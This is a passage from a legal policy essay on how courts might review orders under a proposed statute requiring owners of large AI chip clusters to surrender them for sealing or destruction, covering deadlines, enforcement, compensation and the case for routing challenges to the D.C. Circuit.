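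American law already handles more dangerous property this way. Under the 1998 Act, a judge can order the seizure of a suspected chemical weapon before prosecutors have charged anyone, if there is probable cause and somebody's life or health is in danger. The owner permanently loses the property only after a conviction, and can prevent the forfeiture by showing that the type and quantity of the chemical suited a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research. A chip owner who has broken no law has a stronger claim to a ruling before permanent loss than someone suspected of having a chemical weapon does.

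Waiting would delay destruction by about four months. In the example, the owner requests rehearing on day 305 and the court refuses on day 335. The certiorari petition is due on day 425, the government responds by day 455, and the justices might refuse the case about a month later. Destruction would then move from day 365 to around day 490. In the meantime, the department would have to guard the chips of owners who had filed, but it could destroy everyone else's on schedule.

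Supporters of destruction might object that a new president could withdraw from the agreement and hand the sealed chips back. Other governments know this, and may want the chips gone by a fixed date more than they care about an American company's lawsuit. The strength of this objection depends on how well inspectors can monitor the storage site, and the draft agreement already assumes they can do this for all the chips it consolidates. A government that trusts monitoring for years should be able to trust it for four months, and distrust of the monitoring would be a problem well before any court ruled.

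Delay also hurts the owner, because chips lose value as newer ones come out. An owner who won on day 490 would get back servers that had been idle for ten months. The statute could require the government to compensate the owner for that period. It could also make the government liable for damage in storage, as the 1998 Act does for wrongful acts by officials and inspectors carrying out the treaty. That Act sends such claims to the district courts and bars the United States from claiming its usual immunity.

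The ban on delaying surrender should probably have one exception. An owner who can show that it has fewer chips than the limit should not have to surrender them and wait most of a year for a ruling. The recount would catch most of these mistaken orders. For the rest, the statute could let the court stop a transfer if the inspector's report showed that the cluster was under the limit, which would give judges little room to pause orders for other reasons.

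### Owners who refuse

The 1998 Act also contains a narrow enforcement bar. If a company doesn't pay a fine after it becomes final, the government sues in a district court, and the judge in that suit cannot consider whether the fine was valid. By then the company has received a notice, a chance to ask for a hearing and, if it asked and lost, 30 days to petition. The bar applies only to collecting money, so it doesn't cover criminal prosecutions under the Act, which also makes some of the same conduct a crime.

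A chip statute could use the same division. Suits to make an owner hand over its servers could go to the nearest district court, as the 1998 Act allows for suits to compel any action that the Act or the treaty requires. The judge would check that the owner had received the order and not complied, and would leave the order's legality to the D.C. Circuit. This would meet the conditions Justice Rutledge set for a bar in civil cases.

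Criminal trials raise the doubts that Justice Powell expressed about the Clean Air Act. The 1944 price-control amendments offer a workable answer. They let a defendant with a good excuse for not petitioning earlier ask the reviewing court for a ruling while the trial waits. The Administrative Conference's 2021 recommendation left open how far a defendant may still contest a rule after the special filing period ends, and referred to the Conference's 1982 recommendation.

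The government may need the bar less for chips than it did for beef. The wartime price office had to police countless sales, and it depended on sellers' fear of prosecution. A chip cluster sits in one place, so officials with a court order can collect it. Daily fines would add pressure. The 1998 Act allows fines of up to $25,000 a day when a company obstructs an inspection, and 30 days at that rate would equal the 2025 price of the studio's 24 chips. A fine of that size would ruin a small owner who honestly believed the order was wrong, so the statute should suspend the fines for an owner who has filed a challenge on time and let officials seal the servers.

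### A deadline for the judges

One way Congress could speed up these cases is to give them priority, as it did in the 1998 Act. Anyone subject to a search under the Act can challenge its constitutionality in a district court. Until the end of 2000, the judge had to put that case ahead of all other civil suits except those about unlawful or inhumane confinement, and any appeal went promptly to the full court of appeals. These rules set no date for a ruling. Congress apparently expected the constitutional challenges to come early. In a chip programme, the smallest owners would get their orders in the second year, so a temporary priority would have to last longer.

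A fixed deadline would be stronger. Suppose the D.C. Circuit had 180 days from the petition to decide, Congress cut the time for certiorari petitions from 90 days to 30, and the owner went to the Supreme Court without asking for rehearing. The D.C. Circuit would rule by day 240. The certiorari petition would be due by day 270 and the government's response by day 300. The justices could refuse the case by about day 330, a month before destruction, which would have to wait if they took the case.

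The 180-day limit would require a slightly faster ruling than the D.C. Circuit gave in the Anthropic or TikTok cases. That seems achievable, because Anthropic's case included a second petition and an extra round of briefs. A 120-day limit would put the deadline for judgment on the surrender date, but no recent case of this kind has moved that quickly in a court of appeals, and judges working that fast might rely more heavily on the department's account of the facts.

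Judges might also miss the deadline. The 1944 rule that counted an overdue protest as denied would make no sense for a court, because the owner would lose before a judge had ruled. If the deadline passes, the safest outcome is for the chips to stay sealed. The government would then pay for storage, which would give it a reason to file its briefs on time.

### Arguments about using a single court

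If the D.C. Circuit misread the statute, its error would apply to everyone. Under ordinary review, several courts of appeals consider the same question, and their disagreement often prompts the Supreme Court to decide it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* listed 106 such disagreements that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still unresolved when it was published. If only the D.C. Circuit heard these challenges, there would be no such disagreement to prompt Supreme Court review.

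That is a real loss, but it would matter more in some cases than in others. The Supreme Court took TikTok's case even though no lower courts had disagreed, and it would probably review a ruling that struck down or upheld a whole chip programme. It would be much less likely to take a case about whether two servers in different buildings count as one cluster, even if the D.C. Circuit's ruling was wrong and harmed hundreds of owners. Congress could reduce the risk by having the full D.C. Circuit hear the first challenge to the regulation, as the 1998 Act did for constitutional appeals. All eleven active judges would then consider the definition of a cluster once, and panels would apply it in later cases.

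The list of 106 also supports the case for one court. Companies and agencies live with many conflicting rules for years because the Supreme Court hears few cases. A coalition that counts chips across borders could hardly work if a cluster were legal in Virginia and illegal in Texas. This is probably the best reason for using one court, and it applies much more to the definition than to disputes about one site.

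Owners will also suspect that the government chose its judges. Congress would know who sat on the D.C. Circuit when it wrote the clause, and a majority that wanted the programme to succeed would have an incentive to pick a friendly court. Anthropic's two cases show how much it can matter which judges hear a case, although they arose under different statutes. Defenders of the clause can reply that ordinary review lets owners do the same by looking for a sympathetic judge among 94 districts. Judges also retire, and the programme might outlast most of those now serving.

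If Congress wanted to address the suspicion without giving up uniformity, it could use the existing lottery for petitions filed in several circuits. Owners could challenge the regulation in any circuit during the first ten days, the lottery would pick one court, and the statute would send every later case about the programme there, so neither side could choose the court. Under current law, the draw may not cover petitions that a court clerk forwards to the agency, a gap that the Administrative Conference of the United States asked Congress to close. The main drawback is that the programme might end up in a slow court or one with little experience of national regulation.

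Small owners would have the most trouble with a court in Washington. A company can't represent itself in federal court, so the studio would need a lawyer within 60 days to file a petition over chips that cost around $750,000. A contested appeal could cost a good part of that. Electronic filing removes the need to travel, and the court rules require very little in the petition, which is one reason the Conference advised Congress not to add requirements. The recount would help more than electronic filing or simple petitions, because it would settle the most common mistakes without a lawyer. If the 60 days started when the department answered the request for a recount, an owner would not have to pay for a petition it might not need.

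The court could also receive more petitions than it could handle. In the year to June 2026, the D.C. Circuit received 1,170 appeals, 310 of them from agencies, and decided 78 agency cases on the merits, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. There is no reliable public count of clusters between 16 and 100 chips. If 3,000 owners received orders and one in ten petitioned, the court would get 300 chip cases, about as many as all the agency cases it now gets in a year. It would also be trying to decide them in less than half its usual time.

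The Ninth Circuit, in the West, handles that many petitions by giving most petitioners very little of its time. In the year to September 2025 it decided 1,256 agency cases, most of them brought by immigrants, in a median of 13.8 months. It heard argument in only 131 and decided the rest from the briefs, typically within days of the judges taking up the case. A chip owner who objected only to a miscount might accept that if an inspector had already come to check. But the court could easily overlook an owner's serious argument, particularly in the second year, when the orders to the smallest owners would arrive together.

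Congress could add judges to the court, but the Senate would have to confirm them before they could help. Spreading the orders over more months would delay the programme. Settling the definition in the first case and sending disputes about numbers to a recount would cause less delay, and would leave the court mainly with questions that only judges can decide.
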